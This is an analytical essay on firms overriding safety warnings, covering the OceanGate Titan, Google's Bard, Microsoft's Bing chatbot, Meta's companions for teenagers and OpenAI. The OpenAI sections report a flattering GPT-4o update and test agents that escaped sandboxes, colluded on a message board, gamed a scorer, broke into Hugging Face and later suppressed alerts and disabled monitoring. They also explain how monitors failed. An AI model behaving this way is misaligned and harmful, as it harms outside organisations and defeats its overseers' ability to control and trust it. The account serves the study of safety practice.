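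The claim that safety rules hinder innovation has some merit. The Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dates from 1993, and the agency certifies passenger submersibles only to 150 feet, roughly the limit for rescue by scuba divers. The Titanic lies at about 12,500 feet. Standards can also be very demanding for unusual parts. To approve a viewport of a new shape, engineers must destroy at least five samples, put the window through 1,000 cycles of pressure and keep the material under full pressure for 80,000 hours. That is more than nine years, longer than a small company can wait. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, said there was a need for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to gCaptain.

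But OceanGate could have avoided the nine-year test by accepting a certifiable window. The maker of its first window offered one in an approved shape that fitted the same housing and was rated to 4,000 metres. OceanGate, which had wanted a flat inner face for a better view, turned the offer down. The window probably did not cause the implosion. OceanGate had replaced the first one by then, and the wreckage suggests that the collapse pushed the new one outward.

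The hull was different because no equivalent in carbon fibre had been approved. In *Statement of Patrick Lahey*, the submersible builder Patrick Lahey told Congress that Titan could not have been classed at all because its material degraded with normal use. If he was right, OceanGate faced refusal as well as delay. Much of the time needed for approval would have gone into finding out how many dives the hull could survive, which OceanGate needed to know with or without a certificate.

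Rush also benefited from gaps in the rules. The international guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary, and he took customers to the Titanic for three summers without any regulator approving the craft. The Canadian board has recommended that Canada make the guidelines compulsory for submersibles that use its waters or ships.

Rush also questioned his critics' motives, a tactic Sykes and Matza called "condemning the condemners". In a 2018 email to Rob McCallum, an expedition leader who had urged him to have Titan certified, he complained that established companies used safety arguments to keep newcomers out of a small market. The specialists did have an interest, which they acknowledged when they wrote that an accident would have serious consequences "for everyone in the industry". Lahey, for example, sells submersibles. But a rival's self-interest has no bearing on whether a hull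 is cracked, and two of the critics, Lochridge and the engineering director, worked for OceanGate and lost their jobs by objecting.

### What the passengers agreed to

OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", and at least one paid $250,000 for a place in 2023. They signed waivers that described Titan as experimental and listed death among the risks. Adults are allowed to climb dangerous mountains, and a ban on all risky adventures would be hard to defend. If the passengers had understood and accepted the danger, Rush would have had a reasonable answer to Lochridge, at least about the people aboard.

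But consent only covers risks that people know about. A passenger on dive 80 left believing that the craft had jumped in its carriage and that "there was no damage". OceanGate's published dive total included 49 dives by the scrapped hull, which made the new hull look far better tested than it was. Rush did tell a reporter in January 2020 that tests had found fatigue in the first hull, so a diligent customer could have learned of it, but the Coast Guard concluded that he had given passengers a false sense of safety. OceanGate sent draft waivers in advance but left the detailed discussion and signing until customers had paid and travelled to the port, when backing out was hardest.

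Rush could accept the risk for himself, although he had chosen not to inspect the hull he was relying on. The crews of the 11 ships and four aircraft that searched for Titan had no say in that decision.

### What OceanGate could have tested

Lochridge wanted OceanGate to do what other builders did and prove the hull under pressure before putting people in it. In June 2018 the company lowered its first hull, empty, to 4,000 metres on a line. The second hull went through four pressure-chamber tests and 11 dives no deeper than 170 metres before OceanGate took people to the Titanic.

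Titan then reached the Titanic wreck 13 times without imploding, but those dives were weak evidence that it was safe. If each dive carries the same independent risk p, the chance of 13 safe dives in a row is (1 − p)¹³. With p at 20 percent, that is still about 5 percent, so the record could not confidently rule out a one-in-five chance of disaster on every dive. Fatigue weakens the inference further, because the risk rises as damage accumulates. Safe returns had misled NASA's engineers about the shuttle's seals in much the same way.

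A better test would have been to build a spare hull and pressurize it repeatedly in a chamber until it failed. OceanGate paid $60,200 for five days of chamber time in 2019. At that rate, 50 cycles at one a day would have cost about $600,000, less than three passengers' fares. The spare hull would have cost much more. The test would have given OceanGate some idea of the hull's lifespan and the sounds that came before a collapse, though it would not have reproduced a winter outdoors or the battering from towing.

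OceanGate could also have made more use of the independent engineers it had already hired. Boeing's early feasibility study had warned that damage to the innermost layers could make the cylinder buckle, which is the most likely explanation of the implosion. Collier offered to investigate why its calculations for the second hull differed from the chamber results. OceanGate declined and went on to finish the submersible.

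## Chatbots released in a race: Google, Microsoft and Meta

Executives at Google and Microsoft, unlike Stockton Rush, believed that a competitor had set their timetable. In November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up that worked with Microsoft, released ChatGPT, a chatbot fluent on almost any subject. Within five months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Google released its own, Bard, about six weeks later. Meta followed in early 2024 with AI companions, chatbots that play characters such as a friend or a lover. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta had objected to these products.

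### Bard and the missing recommendation

These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and build a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their replies can be fluent but wrong, which Google had known for years. It announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Later that year, Google blocked its two leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper on the dangers of such models. Both were gone within months, after disputes with the company.

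ChatGPT made Google more willing to take risks. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, and Kent Walker, its top lawyer, told a meeting of the executives who reviewed advanced technology that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

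Her group checked products against Google's AI principles and scored their readiness. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that in December she told the group that products still needed 100 percent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Google asked employees to try Bard before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and its scuba diving advice drew a similar complaint. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the post, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong. Bloomberg's report relied partly on screenshots, which are better evidence than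 recollections. But the comments don't show how Bard compared with ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using, and some staff thought Bard was the safer of the two.

In March two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two unnamed people told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch". Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

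Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports that Gennai also said, in defence, that previews did not typically go through those review steps. An unnamed former employee rejected this and said managers had refused requests to examine Bard's data because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google said these claims were old, reflected one person's view and misrepresented how it launches products.

Gennai and her anonymous colleagues disagree about whether she softened the description of the risks, and only a comparison of the two versions of the document could show who is right. But Gennai herself says that the people who assessed Bard had no say in whether Google should release it.

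### "Only an experiment"

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products the company called experiments. The label mattered more inside Google, where it gave Gennai a reason to disregard a recommendation against release. When a firm exempts experiments from its normal review, the products it knows least about go without that review.

There is a respectable argument for releasing a product early. People use chatbots in ways that no tester thinks of, and some at Google believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster. A staged release can limit harm if it meets four conditions:

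- Few people use the product at first, so a fault reaches hundreds of them instead of millions.
- The firm can reverse the effects on users, and not merely withdraw the software.
- Someone looks for harm, including harm that users don't report.
- The firm decides in advance what result would make it stop, and gives a named person the authority to stop it.

Monitoring is harder in a small release because rare harms are easy to miss. As with Titan's safe dives, a firm that sees no dangerous answers in n conversations can't confidently rule out a rate of about 3/n. After 10,000 such conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations. A careful firm would expand in steps and keep monitoring at each step.

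Google met some of these conditions. It admitted only some users at first and capped the number of interactions, as it explained in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*. It could withdraw Bard at any time, but that would not undo any harm to a diver who had already followed its advice. Gennai promised further training, guardrails and disclaimers, but named no result that would end the experiment. By early April Google was already saying that it would soon build generative AI into its search engine, though a trial of a few weeks could not have shown much.

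Neither the Times nor Bloomberg, writing within a month of the launch, reported that Bard's advice had hurt anyone. A reporter for the Associated Press (2023) found Bard deliberately tame most of the time. The two reviewers may have been too pessimistic, or Google's safeguards may have worked.

Google later renamed the chatbot Gemini and disbanded Gennai's group. In February 2024, Google turned off Gemini's feature for making pictures of people, after users had found a fault in it and a backlash had followed. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, admitted that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range made no sense. He promised "extensive testing" before Google turned it back on.

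### Bing and the problems to fix later

Microsoft had already had a chatbot fail publicly. In 2016 it launched Tay, which Mollman (2023) described as a disaster, and quickly withdrew it after users goaded it into racist replies.

Around May 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees wrote several documents warning that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and undermine the shared facts that society depends on. These were forecasts rather than test results, and a small trial could hardly have confirmed or refuted them.

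Some staff objected more narrowly that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong, according to one person with direct knowledge of the discussions. Microsoft tried to make the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results, which at least addressed the warning. Three people said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build the system. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said key people had access to it.

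The launch won Microsoft much attention, but some early conversations went badly. The Associated Press recalled that the chatbot had compared an AP journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to divorce his wife. (The AP called the chatbot ChatGPT, after the technology it used.) The staff warnings that the Times described did not cover this behavior. The failure of Tay, Microsoft's earlier chatbot, was a better indication of what could go wrong. So were outsiders' conversations with the new chatbot, which is the best argument for a trial with few users.

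After the launch, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team recorded further concerns that users might come to depend on the chatbot, believe its mistakes or take it for a human, since it used emojis and called itself "I". Microsoft had moved most of the team to other groups in October, and it laid off the rest in mid-March. Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

That same month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes only weeks. Because he wrote this after Bing's launch, the email is evidence of how one executive thought about the releases that followed, which were then coming every week, but not of why Microsoft went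 ahead in February.

Schillace had a point that software can be fixed later, unlike OceanGate's hull at the bottom of the Atlantic. Microsoft can correct a wrong answer for every user overnight, but that doesn't help someone who has already acted on it. Fixing faults later also requires people to look for them, and Microsoft had just dismissed a team that was doing so. And if every release is a race that a few weeks can decide, the next product will always seem more urgent than repairing the last one.

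### Meta's companions and teenagers

In January 2023, some Meta employees were sharing memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Mark Zuckerberg was also impatient. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he told staff, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this".

The best evidence of what the safety staff thought comes from internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in the state's lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which became public on January 26, 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbot companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed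 that staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

The filing contains no messages from Zuckerberg, so it shows his decisions only through other people's accounts. According to a February 2024 message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. This accepted Sinha's main point. But a summary of a February 20 meeting says he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public case based on choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.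 Messages from the same exchange show that staff were working on romance chatbots for users under 18.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the state of cherry-picking documents. He said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create romantic chatbots that portray under-18s. The documents do show this, but a ban on explicit talk still allows romantic role-play with a 14-year-old user.

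Meta's written rules allowed much the same thing. In August 2025 Horwitz reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, under which a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it could not describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Stone said that the passages were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. A mistake seems less likely, though possible in such a long document, because several departments had approved the rules and they matched the plans for romance chatbots that employees had discussed in March 2024.

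Choice is a good reason to let adults have racy conversations with adult characters, and Zuckerberg had used similar reasoning when he allowed cosmetic surgery filters on Instagram. But choice doesn't justify refusing parental controls, because being able to switch a chatbot off gives parents more choice.

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) showed that the product did not fully enforce even the limits Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. More than a year after the February message, adults could still find sexualized characters posing as schoolgirls. Meta said it had made it harder for people to spend hours "manipulating our products into extreme use cases". In the newspaper's later tests, the chatbots still often went along with sexual fantasies when users said they were underage, according to NDTV.

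Staff won some changes. Zuckerberg at first resisted limiting companions to older teenagers, but after sustained lobbying Meta barred registered teen accounts from using companions created by other users. His reasons therefore do not meet the definition of a rationalization.

Outside pressure brought larger changes. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, about 19 months after an employee recorded that a similar control had been refused. On January 23, 2026, before the new controls had arrived, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Adults could still use the characters, and teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *Meta halts teen access to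 AI characters* that the New Mexico trial was days away.

The judge in that case, Bryan Biedscheid, dealt with the chatbots briefly in his August 2026 ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). He observed that Meta had spent much of the proceedings explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, but then expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He found such misuse foreseeable and indeed to be expected. His order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from acting out such interactions with a minor. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that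 Meta has said it will appeal.

### Did the first to launch win?

Schillace predicted in his email that the company that launched first would win "just because they got started first". In October 2023 his prediction seemed plausible, and Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, judged that the gamble was working out well for Microsoft.

ChatGPT is the best evidence for his view, because OpenAI's early start forced Google to reorganize, with lasting effects. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) said the company had neglected coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, because it was racing to defend its search engine from ChatGPT.

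Bing's chatbot is evidence against his view that weeks could decide the contest. Microsoft launched it six weeks before Google launched its own. Yet Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025) reported that by May 2025 critics were saying Microsoft had not taken full advantage of the opportunity, despite its early partnership with OpenAI. Anthropic released its first chatbot after ChatGPT and Bing's had appeared, but in April 2026 Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious because Anthropic and other rivals had more effective and popular coding tools.

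Google's hurry in 2023 did not give it a lasting lead either. In July 2026 none of its models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. This ranking reflects developers' preferences, which may differ from the general public's. Axios's sources partly blamed low morale, including burnout among employees who objected to Google's work for the Pentagon. If they are right, overriding staff objections can slow a company down as well as speed it up, though Google denies that morale has held back its models.

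Zuckerberg's own example also counts against the theory. TikTok arrived years after Facebook and Instagram, but 57 percent of American teenagers used it daily in a 2024 Pew survey that Biedscheid cited, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. YouTube, which started early, led with 73 percent.

A handful of products is too few to measure how much a head start helps on average, but enough to show that it doesn't decide the winner by itself. A company that waits for years plausibly loses users and feedback, as Google may have done by holding back Meena. That would be a reason not to shelve Bard indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to release it before the reviewers thought it was ready. It is an even weaker defence of Meta, which could have given parents an off switch without delaying the launch of its companions for adults.

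## OpenAI: a flattering model and the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in

ChatGPT's success made Google and Microsoft hurry, and OpenAI hurried too. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT's model that some of its own expert testers had doubts about. In 2026 two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face.

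### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

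OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, is the fullest account of the decision. It gives only the company's side, but it discloses that some testers had been uneasy, an embarrassing detail that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

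Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk with the model, and ran an A/B test comparing it with the old version among a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. No pre-launch test tracked flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

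The testers' comments fall short of an internal warning, because nobody is known to have said that the update could seriously hurt anyone. OpenAI still had to decide whether to hold it back because of the testers' unease. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

### Why the good numbers misled OpenAI

The trial could not settle the testers' doubts because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. A good result was at least as likely if the model was too flattering as if it was sound. Managers do have sensible reasons to trust a measurement over a hunch. Testers often feel that something is off when nothing is, and a firm that cancelled every launch over vague unease would release very little.

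Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten is too flattering, and that trial users approve of 90 percent of flattering updates and 80 percent of sound ones. A favourable trial then raises the chance that an update is flattering from 10 percent to about 11 percent. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of flattering updates but only 20 percent of sound ones. If their unease is independent of the trial's result, it raises the chance further, from 11 percent to about 27 percent. The update would still probably be fine, but the testers' unease would be a much better reason for OpenAI to spend a few more days looking for a fault than the trial result would be for going ahead.

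User ratings had also helped cause the fault. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, just as a student who has seen the exam paper tends to get a good mark.

Zuckerberg rejected the experts' judgement about beauty filters because he had no data on the harm. OpenAI had good metrics, but they didn't measure the harm its update could cause. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of seeing how it behaved, so its reliance on those metrics was a mistake rather than a rationalization.

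OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was people's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes were useful, but they concerned what OpenAI should check before a launch, and the next serious failure happened during testing.

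### Two employees and a release schedule

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about the company's newest models. They were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring the models properly during tests, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives told them the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

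The New York Times revealed the exchange on September 29, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of that report. The Times saw the employees' messages but paraphrased the executives' answer. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously.

A Chinese summary of the full report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months and felt the company ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, though this doesn't show that either man answered the emails. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said OpenAI took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels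 for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety practices faster.

The Times presented the emails as part of a wider neglect of security. It cited outside researchers who had found ways into OpenAI's systems and who said the company was slow or reluctant to listen. One group, Hacktron, eventually received an apology from Stuckey and a $6,500 reward. But flaws that let intruders in are a different problem from poor monitoring of the company's own models, so the researchers' complaints add only a little to the employees' account.

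### The break-in

An AI agent is a model that can write text and also act on a computer, for example by running programs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left out many of the safeguards in its public products so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

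The first signs appeared in May, during training, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another on a message board and some reached the internet without permission. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had observed both kinds of behaviour late that month. The leaders who later responded to a security incident did not know about the board or see why the messages mattered.

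On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the on-call staff had advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, revoked the agents' access and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7.

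Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On July 19 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, where agents had gained full control of a group of research computers. It connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and told the public the next day. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

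Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the test's automatic scorer, so that they could fool it.

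Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so hacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

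By late September the Times had counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into organizations or tried to. The targets included websites of US government agencies. OpenAI also disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. On September 25 it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and three days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

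### What OpenAI admits and what California alleges

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

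In the table below, "admitted" means that OpenAI has publicly acknowledged a claim, "found" means that outsiders have examined evidence for it, and "alleged" means that someone has made it without public proof.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives about monitoring during tests | Found | The New York Times, from messages it saw |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | Alleged | The two employees, speaking to the Times |
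| Staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, and the work continued | Admitted | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on these tests | Admitted | OpenAI |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Found | METR |
| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | Alleged | California Attorney General's Office |
| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Alleged | California Attorney General's Office, citing what OpenAI told it |
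| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged | California Attorney General's Office |

The figure of 80 would be an admission if OpenAI confirmed it publicly. It would still tell readers little without a list of the incidents, since losing control of an agent might mean anything from a forbidden web search to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. California complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents.

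California alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which safeguards are needed for which capabilities or risks. OpenAI's admission about its monitors helps California's case, but a court would still have to decide whether the policy covered these tests and whether the assurances were misleading.

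California and OpenAI also disagree about how the company discovered the attack. The state says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's report says the company learned of it from its own alert on July 19. On either account, the agents attacked another company for more than two days without OpenAI's knowledge. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed this among the main revelations.

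METR's report is a good source on what the agents did, but not on what executives knew, because METR did not examine whether OpenAI had ignored warnings. OpenAI's own response was also outside the scope. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could redact confidential material, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It also disclosed that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

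OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, along with a colleague. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak, but that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, since it comes from people with reason to be angry with the company, though executives can welcome a warning and still not act on it. The letter gives only one side of the dismissals.

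### "Every major lab"

Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying that California appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other computers, according to the Times. METR had also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

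The Times also reported that OpenAI had the most known cases. That could be because its safeguards were worse or because it investigated and published more than other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, blamed the company's poor security and careless training, but added that other AI companies were not much better.

Pusateri's reply gives OpenAI some defence against the charge that it was unusually reckless. If the problem is common, California may be treating OpenAI unfairly by suing it alone. But a common problem is also easier to foresee, which makes it harder to explain why the company left its monitors off.

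### How well the warning matched the failure

The two employees came closer to identifying what went wrong than Robbie Miller did at Uber. They complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later admitted that the tests that led to the break-in lacked the monitors it used on many training runs. These monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

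The match isn't perfect. The emails are not public, and as reported they contained no prediction that agents would work together or attack another company. If the employees wrote them months before July, they may have had earlier models in mind, since OpenAI only began training the model mainly responsible in May or June.

Better monitoring might also not have been enough. The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the people who investigated the alert let the test continue. Another alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test in response.

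This sequence of signs, repairs and restarts looks like the normalization of deviance. But unlike NASA's engineers, who knew about the earlier damage, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident at OpenAI had not understood what their colleagues saw in May. They were more like the senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's flight without knowing about Mulloy's waivers.

OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to foresee exactly how the attack would happen, because the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, in a sandbox that the company says it had tested. But by July 7, when the tests resumed, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal system, so they could have foreseen that the sandbox might fail again. The case against restarting the tests is therefore much stronger than the case against the executives who answered the emails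 months earlier, before most of this had happened.

### The argument from the schedule

A release date explains why executives wanted quick tests, but it isn't evidence that the monitoring was adequate. It would be a good answer to the employees' concerns only if better monitoring would have caused a long delay that was worse than the risk of going ahead without it.

OpenAI had some reason to hurry. It ran these tests to find out how dangerous its models were and what safeguards they would need, so postponing the tests would have delayed the answers. Monitoring also takes work, and OpenAI says the precautions it took after the break-in required substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost.

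But a company that needs more time to test safely can postpone the release as well. OpenAI had set the date itself, even if it felt pressure from competitors. The schedule was an even weaker reason to hurry tests of the research model, which had no release date. The executives may not have had that model in mind, though, when they answered the emails. OpenAI also didn't save time in the end, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

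OpenAI interrupted the tests on July 5 and began stopping them on July 19, so evidence could change its decisions. The schedule therefore does not count as a rationalization, although the company needed much stronger evidence to stop a test than to start one.

### Why a test can need as much scrutiny as a launch

Firms often save their most careful review for the launch, assuming that a product cannot hurt the public before it is released. Uber's test cars were an exception because they used public roads. OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox on computers it controlled, but the sandbox protected outsiders only as long as the agents could not escape, and the company was testing how good they were at hacking.

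The tests were in some ways more dangerous than a launch, because OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' versions have. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a good reason to remove some of the protections, since a test can't show what a model can do if the model refuses to try. But it could have kept a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and calls a human when something looks wrong, because that doesn't have to make the model less capable.

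The number of agents also made an escape more likely. According to METR, the company launched tens of thousands. If each of 30,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Once the agents could exchange messages, they could all use any way out that one of them had found.

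A review held only before launches would have missed the research model, which OpenAI did not plan to launch. It would also have come too late to catch the behaviour as it developed. During a training run that contributed to the model, complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents became more common, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced some of the cheating. Agents first accessed the internet without permission in May, while training was still under way.

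Scrutinizing every experiment as closely as a launch would waste effort, since many involve weak models or models that can't act on anything. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in any test or reinforcement learning run where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The company expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

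This rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced by requiring the people who want to continue to show that the danger isn't real. If it had applied on June 27 and the alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have needed such evidence to let the test continue. But the rule works only if the alerts reach someone. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

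## AI labs that build what they call dangerous

OpenAI's executives answered two worried employees by pointing to a release date, but that doesn't explain why anyone would build a technology they think might kill everybody. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have faced that question since they began. Both have answered that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. Zeiler said much the same about China and military drones, and Scalzo about face search.

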